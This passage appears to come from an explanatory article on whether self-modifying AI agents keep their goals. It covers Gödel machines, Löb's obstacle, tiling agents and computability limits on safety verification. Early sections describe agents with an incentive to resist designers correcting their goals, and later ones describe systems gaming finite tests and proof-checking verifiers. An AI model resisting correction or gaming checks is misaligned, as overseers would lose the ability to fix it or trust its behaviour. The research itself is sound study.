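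Limiting how fast a setting can change has a similar weakness, since a setting that can move by only 0.1 per revision can still go from 7 to 8 in ten revisions. For slowly changing goals, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which shows that a fixed point exists under weaker conditions but gives no general method for finding it. He only sketches his proofs and doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem fully in a general and realistic way.

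### Keeping the wrong goal

An agent with a motive to preserve its goal may still fail, because it may choose a bad successor or misunderstand its own code. If it succeeds, it preserves whatever goal it started with, even one that its designers got wrong, because the induction about realistic agents works for any u<sub>1</sub>.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct u<sub>1</sub>. In Omohundro's example, people try to make a chess robot play checkers too. If half its games became checkers games, which are worth nothing under its present goal, the expected total of 6 in the chess example would fall to about 3. The robot therefore has the same kind of reason to block this change as it has to refuse the constant utility function. Designers can give a robot a rule for dropping a goal when its owner withdraws it, but the theorem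 doesn't supply one.

Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal also gains from making people less likely to intervene to correct it, even if the goal is human welfare, because it can do this without harming anyone. An agent that is unsure of its objective may prefer to let people overrule it, if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational.

The goal has to include that uncertainty. An agent whose fixed goal is "whatever the town wants from its tank" gains by finding out what the town wants. But if learning replaces the agent's utility function with a new one, a realistic agent will judge the replacement by the old function, and will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

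## Can an agent prove that its successor will keep the goal?

An agent with every reason to keep its goal can still hand control to a successor that loses it. One safeguard is to let the agent change itself only after it proves that the change serves the goal. Researchers have worked out such designs in detail and found that a theorem about the limits of proof is an obstacle to them.

### The Gödel machine

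*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a computer that may rewrite any part of its own software if it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

The machine starts with two programs. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher runs alongside it and generates pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. It is looking for a proof of this statement:

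running this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is

Utility here is usually the expected sum of rewards over the machine's remaining lifetime. As soon as the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

These proofs start from axioms the designers supply, which describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the original software is, how many resources computation uses, which inputs count as rewards, and whatever people know about the environment. The searcher can extend a proof only by a few fixed operations, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so the proof can't contain an invalid step.

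Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine couldn't do better by waiting for another one. The value of keeping the current software already includes the value of any rewrite that its searcher might find later, so a proof that rewriting now is better also proves that it is better than continuing to search.

This theorem takes the axioms and the utility function as given. If an axiom is false, like the assumption about the tank's stuck sensor, the machine may make a change that is provably optimal under its axioms but floods the town. The machine also has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either".

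A machine can most easily prove things about a rewrite that leaves behind a simple fixed program, because it can reason about that program as engineers reason about the tank's valve rule. This is harder if the rewrite keeps a proof searcher. To show that the new software will do well, the machine then has to show that the new searcher's later rewrites will be good, based only on the fact that the searcher will have proved them good.

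### A successor with the same rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". These are agents that approve successors built on the same principles as themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The agents in the paper don't weigh utilities. Each has a goal G and a theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and each follows one rule:

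take action b only if T proves "b → G"

Here "b → G" means "if the agent takes action b, then the goal G is achieved".

Suppose that an agent called Old controls the tank's valve under this rule, and that G is the familiar bound on the level. The engineers offer it a replacement called New, which has the same goal, theory and rule but finds proofs much faster. Handing over the valve is itself an action, so Old needs a proof that it leads to G. The natural argument has three steps:

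1. New takes an action b only if T proves "b → G".
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So any action that New takes leads to G.

Old can establish the first step by reading New's code. The second step is the one that causes trouble. With □φ as shorthand for "T proves φ", Old needs this:

for every action b: □(b → G) → (b → G)

Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked on the problem, calls the argument "perfectly reasonable" in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. The engineers trust T, or they would have given Old a different theory. But Old can't use T to prove that T is trustworthy.

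### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the reason in 1955:

if T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. Löb's theorem can also be written as a single formula, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, where □φ means "T proves φ".

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out what the proof needs. T must be able to carry out three kinds of reasoning about its own proofs:

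- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves that from □(φ → χ) and □φ, □χ follows.
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods supply, for any φ, a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ":

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. The argument runs as follows:

1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves "□ψ → φ", because the two are equivalent.
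2. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ.
3. Together, these give a proof of φ. All of this reasoning is available inside T, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
5. But "□ψ → φ" is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. It follows that T proves □ψ.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

Let b be the action of opening the valve at 9 litres when nobody is drawing water. If T proved □(b → G) → (b → G) for this action, Löb's theorem would give a proof in T that opening the valve leads to G, and the rule would permit New to do it. The same holds for every other action, so if T supported the natural argument in full, the rule would permit everything and offer no protection.

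If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this sort can't prove its own consistency.

Adding the missing step as an axiom doesn't solve the problem. Let T′ be T together with the axiom "whatever T proves is true". An agent that uses T′ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T′. If the axiom also covered the theory that contains it, that theory could prove every statement, by Löb's theorem.

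Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from proving that another program is correct. If New simply opened the valve at 7 litres or less, Old could prove that the level stays in bounds by checking the cases, without mentioning T's reliability. The difficulty arises when the successor chooses its actions by finding proofs of its own, and the first agent can't check those actions one at a time.

### Weaker with each generation

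An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T<sub>0</sub> be some theory, let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus "whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true", let T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> plus the same statement about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>3</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>2</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>1</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>0</sub>. The chain stops there because the sequence has no theory weaker than T<sub>0</sub>.

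Starting at T<sub>1000</sub> allows a thousand generations, but Fallenstein is considering systems that rewrite themselves billions of times. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it. It may therefore be unable to take an action that serves the goal and that a T<sub>3</sub> agent could have justified before handing over to it, even though self-improvement was meant to make the successor more capable.

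"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" builds such a ladder on a real computer, for one of the logics that proof assistants use. A review in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* credits the paper with the first general-purpose system in which one can reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth. Someone has to choose the depth beforehand, and how deep they can go depends on how large an "inaccessible cardinal" they are willing to assume. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite numbers so large that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove they exist.

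### Reasoning about a smarter successor

Old could avoid the second step of the natural argument by proving "b → G" separately for each action New will take. This works for a tank with one valve, but not for a successor much more intelligent than the agent approving it. Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to the summary of their paper in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so the less intelligent agent has to reason more abstractly.

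People can already trust that a machine is pursuing a goal without being able to predict what it will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't have predicted its moves, or they could have played as well themselves. But as the online article *Vingean reflection* points out, they knew how the program searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe that it was trying to win and that it reasoned well about how to do so.

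For agents that use logic, the article expresses this as a syntactic rule that the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers. Old may prove "every action that New takes leads to G", but its argument may not depend on which action New takes. This rule is why Old needs its missing step for every b.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected-utility maximisation, the usual theory of rational choice, doesn't satisfy the principle. The theorem about realistic agents illustrates the problem, because it assumes that the agent knows each modification exactly, and an agent with a smarter successor doesn't have that knowledge.

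### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. One of them, parametric polymorphism, uses a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. An axiom in the agents' theory guarantees only that whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

Suppose Old and New may act only on a proof that the level will stay in bounds for κ more steps. Old can now reason like this:

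1. New acts only if the theory proves that the level will stay in bounds for κ steps.
2. By the axiom, the level will then stay in bounds for κ − 1 steps.
3. The level will also stay in bounds during the step in which Old hands over the valve.
4. So handing over the valve keeps the level in bounds for κ steps.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the statement New has to prove differs by one step from the one Old concludes from it. New uses the same theory and symbol as Old, so it is equally strong and can approve its own successor in the same way.

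The other construction makes each agent's trust in the next depend on a condition about that agent's place in the sequence. Anyone can confirm the condition for a particular place by calculation, but no agent in the sequence can prove that it holds for every place.

A commenter on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* says that parametric polymorphism works only for goals that can be divided into time steps. Replacing the method's parameter κ with an ordinal, a kind of number that can be infinite, allows goals such as "do this eventually, but you may choose the deadline later". Some goals are still hard to express, and the commenter links them to the procrastination paradox.

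In one version of the paradox, the town wants someone to clean the tank once, on any day. Suppose each agent could fully trust its successors' proofs. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that the tank gets cleaned. It can therefore prove that leaving the job to tomorrow's agent leads to a clean tank, so it leaves the job. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever cleans the tank. A reader commenting on *Tiling Agents* concluded that an agent may prove that an action leads to its goal even if the goal is never achieved.

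Cleaning the tank is a liveness property, meaning that it must eventually happen. The agents in the paradox have proofs that it will, but no ranking function, which is a quantity that decreases at each step until the tank is clean. The paradox also suggests that Löb's theorem is more than an inconvenience of formal logic, since the unlimited trust it rules out would have let every agent in the chain put off the cleaning.

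### Weaver's assertible statements

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, points out that a difficulty arises even when the second agent only proves theorems and leaves the acting to the first. Suppose an assistant that uses T tells Old that it has proved "b → G". Old then knows that a proof exists but can't conclude that "b → G" is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

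Letting Old act on the knowledge that a proof exists fixes the simple case but not some related ones. For example, Old may know that T proves A(n) for each number n separately, and still be unable to derive "A(n) is true for every n". Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind always allows this step, because one that did would prove its own consistency.

Weaver solves this by adding the notion of "assertible". A statement is assertible, roughly, if it has a perfect rational justification. An agent may infer that A is assertible from A, but may not in general infer A from "A is assertible". With this restriction, a theory whose arithmetical axioms are true can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without running into contradiction. Weaver then adds a rule that an agent may do anything on the basis of "A is assertible" that it may do on the basis of A. Old can now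 act on the assistant's report, and on what it knows about each n.

Permission for a successor to act on its own is harder. In Weaver's scheme, the first agent has to prove that its action makes G assertible κ<sub>1</sub> times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that G". The second has to prove the same with κ<sub>2</sub>, and so on, where each κ is one larger than the next:

κ<sub>1</sub> = κ<sub>2</sub> + 1, κ<sub>2</sub> = κ<sub>3</sub> + 1, …

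A sequence of ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but the axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. No κ has a definite value, so later agents are in effect held to the same standard as earlier ones.

These agents prove only that the claim that the goal will be achieved is assertible to some unspecified degree, and Weaver's system has no rule for inferring G from this. Weaver admits that the solution, like the two from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, has a "nonstandard flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

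### A verifier that stays the same

Weaver also mentions a simpler option, letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying system, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares describe a design of this type, in which a suggester proposes actions, each with a proof that it is acceptable, and a verifier checks the proof before carrying out the action.

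The suggester can be a huge neural network that retrains itself every night. Nobody has to approve its changes, because the verifier checks each proof the same way regardless of how the suggester has changed. A worse suggester finds fewer proofs, and when it finds none, the tank takes a default action. The gatekeeper in the proposals for guaranteed safe AI has much the same role as the verifier. People choose the verifier's theory, so they can trust it for reasons outside the theory itself.

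For this to work, the condition that the verifier checks must not depend on its own later decisions. Whether opening the valve now keeps the level in bounds forever depends on what the verifier approves afterwards, so proving it would require the step that the natural argument is missing. But the verifier could check only whether the next level will be between 5 and 9 litres. The engineers have already proved that some acceptable action exists from every level in that range, so by induction the system can stay in that range forever. Goals without such an invariant are harder to fit into the design.

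The drawback is that the verifier and its theory can never change. If the suggester proposes a faster verifier, or a second machine with its own verifier, the system has to evaluate a successor that itself acts on proofs.

How much this matters depends on what people want the system to do. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling, accepts that the Löbian obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves to superintelligence. But the commenter would rather see work that assumes a "fixed meta level", in which some part of the learning algorithm does not change while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. This might make it easier to show that the AI will have desirable properties.

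### Belief and probability

Löb's proof works for anything that obeys the same rules as □, including some accounts of belief. Let Bφ mean that an agent believes φ. In the standard logic of belief, the agent never believes a contradiction, and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach shows that these principles clash once the agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs:

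1. The agent doesn't believe any contradiction. Let ⊥ stand for one, so B⊥ is false.
2. Since B⊥ is false, "B⊥ → ⊥" is true.
3. The logic lets the agent believe its theorems, so the agent believes "B⊥ → ⊥".
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes ⊥.

Ahrenbach finds that several other well-known logics of knowledge and belief fail in similar ways, and offers two that are "Löb-safe". Both replace the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it with a weaker condition. In one of them, an agent believes φ only if, as far as it can tell, it might know φ. Both keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true.

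Ahrenbach thinks such modesty suits human-like agents, but the paper contains no result about successors. The remedy also isn't available to an agent that acts on proofs in T. Checking a proof is a calculation, and a theory strong enough for arithmetic can describe that calculation. The principle □φ → □□φ therefore holds for such a theory, and a designer can't remove it.

Another possible solution is to use agents that reason with probabilities. The researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to them, but he didn't show that they can trust their successors. Fallenstein warned the same year that the problem was unlikely to disappear by itself, because simple ways of reasoning about one's own probabilities lead to similar paradoxes. Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework that avoids these contradictions, but no computer could carry out its calculations.

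### Tiling theorems for agents that maximise utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows up Armstrong's observation with positive results. By its definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A design tiles if an agent with that design trusts its later selves. The definition of trust also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and an AI system letting people make their own decisions about it.

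Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Someone who has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), so an updateless agent pays. Such an agent seems to have little reason to restrict its future choices, because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act.

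In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in advance never has to trust a later self to work something out.

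Their main theorem is about a version that chooses one action at a time. This agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same decision rule. The idea of the proof is that forcing a particular future action can't be better than leaving the later self to pick the best one. To get there, they assume among other things that:

- each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and can't force further modifications;
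- the agent doesn't fall into traps where its choices are each reasonable but bad together;
- the agent's estimate of how well its future choice will turn out is at least as high as the value of the best option.

They illustrate the traps with an agent that must press either a green or a red button, twice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red too.

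Demski and colleagues are most critical of the assumption about estimates. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which is close to what the Vingean principle rules out. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, loosens the assumption. If the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, no self-modification looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. This result is conclusive only if the error shrinks towards zero for all modifications at once as the agent learns.

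Even the full theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still change itself. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches. They hope to use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, to extend the results to agents that haven't worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. This is difficult partly because such an agent's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and updateless decision theory defers to early beliefs. They also expect some limit on self-modification to remain in any realistic theorem. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come.

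### Does any of this apply to learned systems?

A large language model doesn't decide what to do by proving theorems. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews AI systems that improve themselves and finds that their developers have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates or benchmark scores. Current models also lack an adequate description of their own workings, which the Gödel machine has from the start. These differences don't by themselves show that Löb's theorem is irrelevant to the systems people are building.

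Fallenstein calls the use of proofs a "toy model", and Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge in their report that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Both researchers defend the work as a way to understand how any system could reason reliably about its successors.

Fallenstein gives two reasons to expect the work to carry over. One is that Löb's theorem belongs to a large family of results about self-reference, which includes Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The other is that limited computing power doesn't obviously help. Ahrenbach cites Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

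The other argument is that each rewrite must carry very little risk of changing the goal. A risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would give a system a 99% chance of keeping its goal through a billion rewrites. Fallenstein argues that no experiment could establish a risk that low, because developers need to know how the system will behave once it is far more capable than anything they can simulate. Formal proof is the only known method that gives that much confidence.

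Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested using a statistical tool called a martingale instead. This approach relies on failures being correlated across steps rather than independent. If the same few systems accounted for all the failures, a 0.1% risk at each step could leave 99.9% of systems intact after 1,000 steps, compared with 37% if the risks were independent. Fallenstein accepted that this allows slightly larger risks, but thought most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

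This argument shows why developers would want proofs, but not that they can get them. Any proof also relies on assumptions about hardware and the world, and it would be hard to make those reliable enough for a failure chance of one in 100 billion. Fallenstein expects the system to handle uncertainty about them with probabilities and error correction.

A more general reply is that any reasoner that approves a successor by its own standards has only those same standards for judging whether they are good. This is true even if it doesn't use proofs or rewrite itself billions of times. For example, a language model that tends to dismiss evidence that its surroundings are real may see nothing wrong with a new version of itself that has the same tendency. Löb's theorem gives an exact form of this circularity for one kind of reasoner. Nobody has proved an equivalent for language models, and they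 can use evidence that a theory like T can't. Developers can, for instance, compare a model's past judgements with known answers to see how often it was right. It is still an open question how far a good record on such cases extends to successors that are more capable than anything in the record.

In the interview with Fallenstein, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, doubted that formal verification could ever scale to a whole AI system. Fallenstein expected future AI systems to be "up to the task" of proving theorems about all their own parts. For some parts the theorems would be modest, such as a limit on how long an image-processing algorithm takes to run, since the system can recover from a misread image. The code that checks whether a rewrite preserves the goal would need much stronger theorems. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries support the prediction that AI systems could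 do the proving, at least for ordinary programs, but they don't include the theorem that a self-modifying system would need about its goal.

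## Does computability theory rule out verifying goal preservation?

Computability theory studies which questions a computer program can answer, however much time and memory it has. Some of its theorems show that no program can answer certain questions about all other programs. Löb's theorem limits an agent that judges its successor by its own proofs, but these theorems apply to any automatic checker, including one that engineers run from outside. They are correct, but they rule out less than people sometimes conclude. Some researchers, for example, have concluded from them that nobody can verify that a general AI system will stay safe as it changes itself.

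### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program that runs H on its own code and makes H's prediction wrong, by running forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping if H predicts that it won't.

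The logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, worded it as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". In today's terms, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, as long as two conditions hold:

- The property depends only on the function the program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. "Has fewer than 100 lines" isn't such a property.
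- Some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof shows that a checker for such a property would also solve the halting problem. Take the property "outputs 'shut' when the tank's sensor reads 9", and suppose a checker could tell which controllers have it. Let Good be a controller that does. To find out whether some program M stops on an input w, write a new controller that responds to any reading as follows:

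1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Then do whatever Good does.

If M stops on w, the new controller gives the same outputs as Good, though perhaps much later, so it has the property. If M runs forever, the new controller never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether M stops on w. No program can decide this for every M and w, so the checker can't exist.

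The same proof works for any property that a silent program (one that never outputs anything) lacks. For a property that a silent program has, such as "never outputs 'open' at a reading of 9", the proof replaces Good with a controller that lacks the property and reverses the interpretation of the checker's answers.

### Every program or this program?

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly decides whether any given program preserves its goal, but, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes, it does not rule out settling the question for a particular program. For example, no algorithm can tell for every C program whether it always finishes, yet the seL4 team proved that every request to their kernel finishes.

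It is also possible to settle whether every program in a large family stops, if the family is finite. A Turing machine is a very simple computer with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports a proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), about machines with five states. It lists 181,385,789 machines and whether each one stops when started on a blank tape. Anyone with another five-state machine can convert it to a standard form and look up the answer.

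For larger families, a checker can be useful if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes tools that try to prove that a program will finish. These tools may return "unknown", but any other answer must be correct. The halting problem doesn't rule out such tools.

For any fixed set of axioms, some individual programs behave in ways that the axioms can't prove. For example, a program could search through the proofs of a theory T and stop if it finds a contradiction. If T is consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem T can't prove this. A stronger theory can, and engineers rarely need to use such a program to control a system.

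### Systems built to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose starting from a finite set of verified parts and combining them only in ways that preserve the desired property, so that the resulting system is guaranteed to have it. They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. They also want a guarantee that every system will stop.

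An ordinary neural network meets this last condition, because it performs a fixed number of simple steps. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> of them and show each output to the judge. The question is then decidable, but running every input is usually impractical, because even a small photograph can take up over 24,000 bits.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, which runs the judge on each output as the network produces it and replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts. For the tank, the filter could replace "open" with "shut" whenever the reading is above 7. The filter works for any network that always stops, however badly trained, but the system would be useless if the filter replaced too many outputs. They think the main difficulty is writing the judge.

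They also warn that the guarantee can disappear when a language model runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the loop may never end. Their remedy is a counter, or some other built-in mechanism, that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2<sup>80</sup> steps, and few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one. A computer that checked a billion cases per second would still need about 38 million years to check 2<sup>80</sup> cases.

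Guaranteeing that a system stops does not make its other properties decidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues state. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) studies programs that always stop, roughly those in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop begins. No algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it outputs 0 for at least one input.

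For example, suppose the tank's controller receives the reading and the current step number, t. It runs M on w for t steps. If M stops at exactly step t, the controller opens the valve regardless of the reading. Otherwise, it follows the usual rule. Each decision takes a limited time, so the controller always responds. But to determine whether it would ever open the valve at a reading of 9, a checker would have to determine whether M ever stops on w.

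Some questions become decidable for programs that always stop. For example, a checker can find out what such a program outputs for the input 0 by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) identifies exactly which properties are decidable for this kind of program. In Melo and colleagues' example, however, the limit on input length matters as much as the guarantee of stopping. If the system's lifetime is also limited, there are only finitely many cases to check.

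### Finite machines of every size

In a 2026 reply, Gumbau argues that restricting AI systems to finite machines only moves the difficulty. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, the logic of statements such as "every tank has a pipe to another tank". A checker can test such a statement on any one finite arrangement of tanks and pipes by examining each tank and pipe. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it is true of all finite arrangements.

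This proof also relies on the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a first-order statement that describes a complete record of M running and then stopping, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. Some finite arrangement fits this description exactly when M stops, because an endless run has no complete finite record. The negation of this statement is therefore true of all finite arrangements exactly when M never stops. A computer can search for a counterexample by trying larger and larger arrangements, but if there isn't one, the search never ends.

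Gumbau concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. Even for a single finite machine, checking a specification in a sufficiently expressive logic can be PSPACE-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, where "reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. Gumbau summarises the position as a trilemma in which no verifier for general AI systems can have all three of these features:

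- It is sound, so it never approves an unsafe system.
- It is complete, so it approves every safe one.
- It is tractable, so it answers in a reasonable time.

The reply is right that a check of one machine doesn't automatically carry over to a larger one. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only an algorithm that handles every statement. People can still prove particular statements about machines of every size, as in the proof for a water tank with any threshold t. PSPACE-hardness describes the worst cases, and Melo and colleagues had already conceded that checking every input is intractable. Their filter avoids both problems if the judge is fast, because the judge has to assess only one output at a time.

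### When a program replaces itself

Gumbau's more original result is about programs that change. Let Φ be an algorithm that takes any program and produces its successor, and let P be the property that people want to keep, such as a safety property. The theorem has three conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- A silent program lacks P, and so does its successor.
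- At least one program has P but has a successor that lacks it.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves P. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies because the property "Φ preserves P" depends only on the function a program computes (the first condition), and because some programs have the property (the second condition) and others don't (the third).

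This theorem is correct, but "preserves" has an unusual meaning in it. A program counts as preserving P if it and its successor both have P, or if both lack it. A system that is unsafe both before and after the change therefore counts as preserving safety.

Engineers have usually verified the current program already and want to know whether the next one will be safe too. Gumbau states in a corollary that this question stays undecidable even if the current program is known to have P, and that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. Gumbau concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever".

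### Testing the corollary

The paper's own example contradicts the first part of the corollary. In that example, P is "gives an output for every input", and Φ produces a successor that gives the old output for input 0 and runs forever on every other input, so no successor has P. Engineers who know that the current program has P can therefore always answer correctly that P will be lost.

The theorem still holds in this example, because an algorithm for all programs would first have to determine which ones have P now. That is undecidable, but the engineers already know that their program has P. The corollary's proof wrongly assumes that an algorithm for programs with P would also settle the question for all other programs.

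For other choices of P and Φ, the first part of the corollary is true. Let P be "gives an output for input 0", and let Φ shift the function by one place:

new f(y) = old f(y + 1)

The theorem's conditions hold because the successor's function depends only on the old program's function, a program that never gives an output still gives none after the change, and a program that gives an output only for input 0 loses that output.

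Given any program M and input w, we can write a program that outputs 0 immediately on input 0, and on any other input first runs M on w and then outputs 0. Its text is enough to show that it has P. After the shift, its successor responds to input 0 as the old program responded to input 1, so it outputs 0 if M stops on w and otherwise outputs nothing. An algorithm that could tell whether P survives the shift, even just for programs known to have P, would therefore solve the halting problem.

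The same Φ also refutes the second part of the corollary. Suppose the original program returns its input unchanged. Then the functions computed by the program and its successors are:

y, y + 1, y + 2, y + 3, …

The system never stops changing, because after n changes its output for input 0 is n. Yet we can prove by induction that it always has P. The original program gives an output for every input. If a program does this, so does its successor, since old f(y + 1) exists for every y. Every program in the sequence therefore gives an output for every input, including 0.

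The proof works because it uses a stronger property than P. If "gives an output for every input" holds before a shift, it still holds afterward, while "gives an output for input 0" may not. The proof that the tank's level is never exactly 4 also needed a stronger property.

| Property the current program has | Change | Does the successor have it? |
|---|---|---|
| An output for every input | Keep only input 0 | Never |
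| An output for input 0 | Shift by one | Undecidable in general |
| An output for every input | Shift by one | Always |

The tank's controller could also keep changing its own threshold safely, for example by resetting it to 5, 6 or 7 litres before any step. With each of these thresholds, a level between 5 and 9 leads to another level between 5 and 9, so the bound holds however often the controller resets it. Gumbau accepts that restricting Φ to a few permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this gives up some capacity for self-improvement. Even a Φ that meets all the theorem's conditions can allow a system to change forever and provably keep P, as the shift example shows.

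### Tests and supervisors

Gumbau also proves that testing can't provide a lasting guarantee. Suppose at each stage a verifier checks a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs and approves the system if it behaves well on all of them. Then there is a sequence of systems that are all approved but all unsafe, because each behaves well on exactly the inputs the verifier will check and badly on all others.

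This is a good reason to distrust tests that a system could anticipate. It doesn't apply to proofs, because a verifier that can read a program's text doesn't have to rely on watching how the program behaves.

In another theorem, Gumbau argues that an AI supervisor capable of auditing a general AI system must itself be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The theorem assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself. But a proof checker can stay fixed while the system it checks changes, so it doesn't need another AI system to supervise it.

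Gumbau discusses designs in which a system must provide a proof that an action is safe before taking it, and objects that such a system could not take some safe actions because their proofs are too complex.

### The price of never approving a bad change

That objection identifies a real drawback. Where preservation is undecidable, as it is for the shift, a checker that always answers and never approves a bad change must reject infinitely many good ones. If it wrongly rejected only a finite number, engineers could turn it into the perfect checker that the theorem rules out by giving it a list of those exceptions. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for automatic gates that accept or reject updates to AI systems.

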